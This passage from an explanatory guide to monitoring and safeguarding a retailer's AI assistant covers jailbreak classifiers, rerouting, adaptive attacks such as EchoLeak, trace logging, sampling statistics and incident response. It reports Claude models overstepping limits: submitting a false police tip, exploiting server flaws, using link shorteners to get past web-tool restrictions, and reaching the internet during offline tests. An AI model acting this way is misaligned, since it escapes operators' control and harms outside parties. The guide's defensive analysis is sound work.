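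Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation. This raised costs, so they used a cheaper classifier to select suspicious exchanges for a stronger one. In the final system, a probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Production requests refused |
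|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

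The reduction in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in security over the first row is less certain. If testers had found weaknesses at the earlier rate, they would have expected 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models and were tested in different programs.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the original 0.38%, but the first is a percentage of requests and the second is a percentage of conversations. A closer comparison, from the table, is 0.050% against 0.073%. At the retailer's volume, that would be 500 refusals a day instead of 730. Some of these refusals would be correct, because the rate covers all refused requests.

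### Claude Fable 5 and rerouting

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used classifiers to send some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the cybersecurity classifiers to catch even requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was much larger than in earlier releases, so a minor jailbreak would be more likely to unlock something harmless than something dangerous.

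SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions ran without any rerouting, so up to 5% were rerouted at least once. That upper limit is far above the earlier classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05%, though the first figure counts sessions and the second counts requests. Anthropic could accept more false alarms partly because most rerouted users still got an answer.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but did not publish how many it missed. Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

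A classifier that Anthropic trained to close a security gap in Fable 5 also flagged more harmless programming requests. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws, after which the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

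Anthropic first handled a third group of requests, about building advanced AI models, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash after readers found in the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would weaken its answers to such requests. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower because attackers can't easily probe them. The company called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and made the switches visible. Hidden switches are especially harmful to operators, whose engineers could spend days looking for a fault in their own prompts.

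Rerouting also makes a model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5, because it refused some test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. A score reported for Fable 5 could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8.

The newer Fable 5.2 still reroutes requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* notes that the classifiers read files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message. An email that the retailer's assistant retrieves could therefore trigger a block even if the customer's question is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the application must then remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or later requests in the conversation will fail too.

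Automatic switching is off by default in the API. If the retailer turns it on, it should record which model wrote each answer and make sure its rate limit on the weaker model is high enough. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a request stays refused if the weaker model is overloaded. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

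The same page describes a block that an ordinary application could trigger by accident. Anthropic uses a classifier to restrict attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, and a tool with a field called "reasoning" can set it off. In this case, no other model takes over, and Anthropic charges for the refused request. If the retailer's refund tool has such a field, the retailer should replace it with one for a short explanation of the decision.

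### Attacks designed for a particular guardrail

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated most of the 12 published defenses they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. The EchoLeak attack used the same approach on a small scale, with an email worded to get past Microsoft's injection classifier. A guard's score on a fixed list of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against someone who can study it.

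Anthropic agrees that probably no model can be fully resistant to jailbreaks, but argues that layers of defense make successful jailbreaks hard to find. Its tests partly support this. Attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak against the separate input and output checks, and 100 hours to find the only one against the exchange classifier. Disguising a question can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another.

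Making attacks hard to find protects a system less once someone has found one that works, because others can copy it. Red-team results also go out of date. An outside program spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* notes that the UK's AI security institute had already made early progress toward one.

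The retailer can treat repeated attempts as evidence of an attack. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing the guardrail and the retailer locks an account after five flags, an attacker has about a 23% chance of getting through before the lock. Someone who already knows a working message needs only one attempt and leaves no flags. They still can't get more than the price paid, because the payment code enforces that limit regardless of the message.

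## Monitoring answers and responding to failures

Some bad answers will get past every guardrail and reach customers with a 200 status. The retailer has to score its own live answers to learn how many are bad, and it needs a record of what happened inside each request to find out why.

Methods for this kind of monitoring are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained about a lack of trusted standards, and some were unsure what to measure. The report divides monitoring into six areas: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Google's four golden signals mostly cover operations, so a service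 can look healthy on all four while failing in the other areas.

### What to record for each request

When a customer complains that the assistant refused a refund for a cracked kettle, an engineer has to find out which step went wrong. Applications usually record a request as a trace, which contains one span for each step. A span holds the step's start and end times and a set of named values. The trace for the kettle request would have spans for the document search, each model call, the order lookup, the refund call and the guardrail checks.

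| What to record | What an engineer can find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, system prompt, tool descriptions and search index | Whether the bad answers began with a change |
| Reference numbers and versions of the retrieved passages | Whether the search found the 90-day rule for damaged goods |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | Whether the order lookup returned the right order |
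| Input, output, thinking and cached tokens | Whether old messages dropped out or an agent went into a loop |
| Stop reason | Whether the answer was complete, cut off or refused |
| Guardrail scores and decisions | Whether a check missed a bad answer or blocked a good one |
| Customer feedback | Which traces to read first |

The trace has to show the context the application sent. When two processes overwrote each other and lost the damage report, an engineer could find the fault only by comparing that context with the customer's messages. Storing the full context for every request wastes space, because most of it is the same system prompt and policy passages. The application can store each version of those once and keep only the customer's text with the trace. It should also store a hash of the full context (a short code that changes if any character changes) so that an engineer can confirm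 a rebuilt context matches the original.

Thumbs-up ratings are weak evidence of a good answer, since customers also give them to replies that make false promises. Requests for a person, repeated questions and further contact with the shop a few days later are more informative. Each reply needs a reference number that connects a later complaint to the reply's trace.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

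OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for traces and other measurements, so an operator can change monitoring products without rewriting its application. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span named after the operation and the model, such as `chat claude-opus-5`, for each model call. According to the database company Greptime (2026), later versions added evaluation results, spans for document searches, and counts of cached and reasoning tokens. They also dropped a design that recorded each message as a separate event, because long conversations produced too many events to search easily.

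The conventions aren't final. Wang (2026), writing for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development" and had made no official release there by August 21. Names can still change, as when `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. If the retailer's dashboard counted errors under the old name, the count would fall to zero after the update and look like an improvement. The retailer can still use the conventions, but it should stay on one version until it has tested the next and set an alert for missing data.

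### Logs that contain what customers wrote

Diagnosis needs examples, and the examples contain names, addresses and whatever else customers type, such as a card number or a medical reason for returning something. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs "in a privacy preserving manner". The three main methods each make some faults harder to find:

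| Method | What remains | Which faults become harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Conversations without names, addresses and numbers | Faults that involve the removed details |
| Short retention | Complete conversations for a few weeks | Faults that come to light late |
| Aggregate analysis | Descriptions and counts of similar conversations | Rare faults and individual complaints |

Redaction software finds card numbers with pattern rules and names with a trained classifier. If 300,000 messages a day contain a name and the software catches 99% of them, 3,000 names a day still end up in the log. Redaction can also hide mistakes. If the assistant gives one customer another customer's address, a log that replaces both addresses with "[ADDRESS]" won't show the error, but one that uses labels such as "ADDRESS_1" and "ADDRESS_2" will. Even in a well-redacted log, timestamps and details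 of what a person did may be enough to identify them.

Deleting logs sooner limits how much a thief can steal. After a year, the retailer's log would hold about 30 million requests with a 30-day limit, instead of 365 million without one. But if a fault lasted 72 days before anyone noticed, the conversations from the first 42 days would be gone. The retailer could keep the text for 30 days and the rest of the trace, such as versions, passage numbers and order numbers, for a year, so that staff could still work out which orders a fault affected. Order numbers identify customers, so this longer record needs strict access limits too.

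Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, is an example of aggregate analysis. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group, and the tool discards groups that are too small. The retailer's analysts might see "customers asking about damaged kettles" with a count of 4,000, without reading any of the chats. This is a good way to discover uses or complaints that nobody thought to look for. However, if the minimum group size were 1,000, a fault that affected 200 customers might never appear. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's developers call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off".

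The retailer probably needs all three methods. Most staff can work from aggregates, while a few investigators are allowed to open redacted conversations for a stated reason, and each access is recorded.

### Random samples and targeted samples

If the retailer samples 10,000 answers at random and finds ten bad ones, its best estimate is that 0.1% of answers are bad, or 1,000 a day. Because ten is a small count, the true figure could plausibly be between about 500 and 1,800 a day.

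Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare harms. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. In one of the four cases, a model uploaded a malicious software package, and in another, a model attacked a real company's website across four runs. If the four cases had filled ten transcripts in total, a random sample of one million transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

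A targeted sample concentrates on requests where harm is more likely or more costly. For the assistant, these include large refunds, repeated tool calls, guardrail scores just below the threshold, and conversations in which the customer asked for a person. Such a sample exaggerates the overall rate unless the retailer corrects for how it chose the requests. The correction estimates the number of bad answers in each group separately and adds them up:

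$$\text{total bad} = \sum_h N_h \times \frac{b_h}{n_h}$$

where $N_h$ is the number of answers in group $h$, $n_h$ is the number scored and $b_h$ is the number found to be bad. Suppose the retailer scores 2,000 of the 20,000 daily answers to refund questions and finds 20 bad ones, then scores 4,900 of the other 980,000 and finds five. The estimates are 200 and 1,000 bad answers, for a total of 1,200, or 0.12%. Simply dividing the 25 bad answers by the 6,900 scored would give 0.36%, three times too high.

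### Correcting a judge model's count

Reading 10,000 answers at a minute each would take staff about 167 hours, so operators often have a judge model do most of the scoring. A judge's flagged rate can be very different from the true rate of bad answers. If $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, $c$ is its specificity and $p$ is the true rate, the flagged rate is

$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term is the bad answers that the judge catches, and the second is the good answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

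$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and it flags 1.094% of answers. The true rate is then $0.00094/0.94$, or 0.1%. Without the correction, the retailer would think it had almost 11 times as many bad answers as it does.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is really 99.2%, the same flagged rate gives a true rate of 0.31%, or 3,100 bad answers a day instead of 1,000. If the retailer enters 98.8%, the formula gives a negative rate, so either that figure is wrong or the sample was unusual. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 95% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

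Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would require staff to label about 38,000 good answers, which would take more than 600 hours. Even then, the estimated rate of bad answers could be anywhere from about zero to 0.2%.

It's cheaper to have people check only the answers the judge flags. The judge could score 100,000 random answers for about $500 and flag 1,094 of them. Staff could read those in about 18 hours and might confirm that 95 are bad. Dividing 95 by the judge's sensitivity of 95% gives an estimate of 100 bad answers, or 0.1%, with a margin of about 0.02 percentage points. The judge's specificity doesn't affect this estimate, because staff have removed the false alarms.

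The judge's sensitivity remains hard to verify. If it missed five bad answers among the 98,906 it didn't flag, staff who read 1,000 of the unflagged answers would probably find none of them. The retailer can test the judge on deliberately altered answers, as with the grounding check, but real mistakes may be subtler. People also make mistakes, so two employees should label some of the same answers to show how often they disagree.

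A judge whose error rates aren't known precisely can still detect a change, as long as those rates stay the same. With 10,000 scored answers a day, the example judge would normally flag about 109, give or take 20. If the true rate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, it would flag about 156, and the retailer could investigate the next day. Flags could also increase because the judge's error rates changed, for instance if customers started asking about a new product that the judge's instructions don't cover, so staff should check some of the new flags before anyone changes the assistant.

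### What a perfect test score allows

Suppose the assistant passes all 3,000 of its tests. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, it gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, so the retailer's application could pass every test and still give about 1,000 bad answers a day. To show that there are probably no more than ten a day, the retailer would need 300,000 tests in a row without a failure. A judge with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 3,000 of those answers, and staff would have to review and clear each one.

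The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real requests, which tests written by staff are not. Models may also behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the behavior of agents in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was correct.

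This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they recognize a test. The result covers one kind of safety decision by agents on long tasks, so operators can't assume their live service is safer than their tests suggest. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". The retailer can use tests to decide whether to release a version, but it should estimate its failure rate from live answers.

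### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test normally has only two outcomes, pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test request by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that it would produce a bad answer. A request that passes every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

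Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test request, either from the model's token probabilities or by generating many answers to it.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

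The line corresponds to the formula

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds, and the fit determines $C$ and $\gamma$.

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this continues, the riskiest request will have a probability of about one in 460 among 10,000 requests, one in 60 among 100,000, and one in 15 among a million. The 1,000 tests, with one answer each, would almost certainly have shown no failures, but a day of live traffic would have roughly a 70% chance of producing at least one.

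Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

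The forecast depends on only ten requests, so a different test set can change it considerably. The method also assumes that live requests resemble the test requests. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. This takes less computation than judging whole answers, but it may not match the real risk.

Cost is another problem for the retailer. If its provider doesn't return token probabilities, the retailer would have to generate many answers to every test request. At $0.0075 per answer, generating 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 requests would cost $75,000. The method is more practical for model providers and for operators that run their own models.

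### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I may have information regarding this case". The model left the name and contact fields blank.

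Anthropic discovered the fake tip on September 28, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it didn't mislead investigators. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

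User complaints exposed most of the quality problems in Claude Code and ChatGPT, but nobody could complain here because no customer had asked for the tip, and the spam filter hid it from the people who might have questioned it. Automated jobs like this one therefore need their own monitoring.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists three other kinds of incident, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to get past limits on its web tool. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune, Anthropic's report describes most of the behaviors as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic shut down the process that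 had sent the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off internet access during internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier might not have stopped the tip, because the model was supposed to be online. Ordinary code could have let the model fill in forms but not submit them.

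The retailer can apply the same idea to every action that affects someone outside the company, such as a refund or an email to a supplier. Its code should allow only destinations on an approved list, and an employee should review a sample of these actions each day even if nobody has complained.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose an employee checking the judge's flags finds that the assistant has been promising free courier collection of damaged kettles. The retailer should already have a plan for responding, with one person in charge of each incident. Another participant in the workshops Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly.

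The retailer can contain the harm before it knows the cause. It can block answers that contain "free" and "courier", although this will miss other wordings. It can also disable a tool, switch to another model, restore the previous prompt or send the affected questions to staff. Sending all 20,000 daily refund questions to staff at $5 each would cost about $4,200 an hour, so the retailer should start with questions about damaged kettles unless the fault has spread further. If the assistant were revealing customers' addresses, shutting it down completely would be justified. Staff should practice using these controls, because untested controls may not work.

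To preserve the evidence, the retailer has to stop automatic deletion of the relevant traces, and an engineer should copy the prompt, settings and search index before anyone corrects them. Rebuilding the index first may erase the passage that caused the false promise. The retailer should also save the provider's request numbers, in case the provider is at fault.

**Finding the affected customers.** A search for "free courier" misses answers that make the false promise in other words. If the traces show that the promise began when an update added the policy on large appliances to the passages retrieved for kettles, an engineer can list every answer about a kettle that has used that passage since the update. A judge can then pick out the ones that make the promise. If 1,000 customers a day received the promise for 12 days, a search that finds 95% of them would still miss 600, so support staff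 also need instructions for customers who come forward on their own.

**Correcting the damage.** The retailer may have to honor the promises, as Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt. It should also remove the false statement from cached answers and saved notes, or the assistant may repeat it even after the retailer fixes the prompt and index. If the incident affects another organization, the retailer should tell that organization promptly, even if it can't yet fully explain the cause.

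**Adding tests.** An engineer should add the original request to the evaluation set, along with several variations, such as a cracked toaster and a question in Spanish. Before relying on the new tests, the engineer should run them on the faulty version that the retailer preserved. Because answers vary, each test may need many runs. If the faulty version passes them all, the tests can't detect the fault, and the engineer needs to write better ones.
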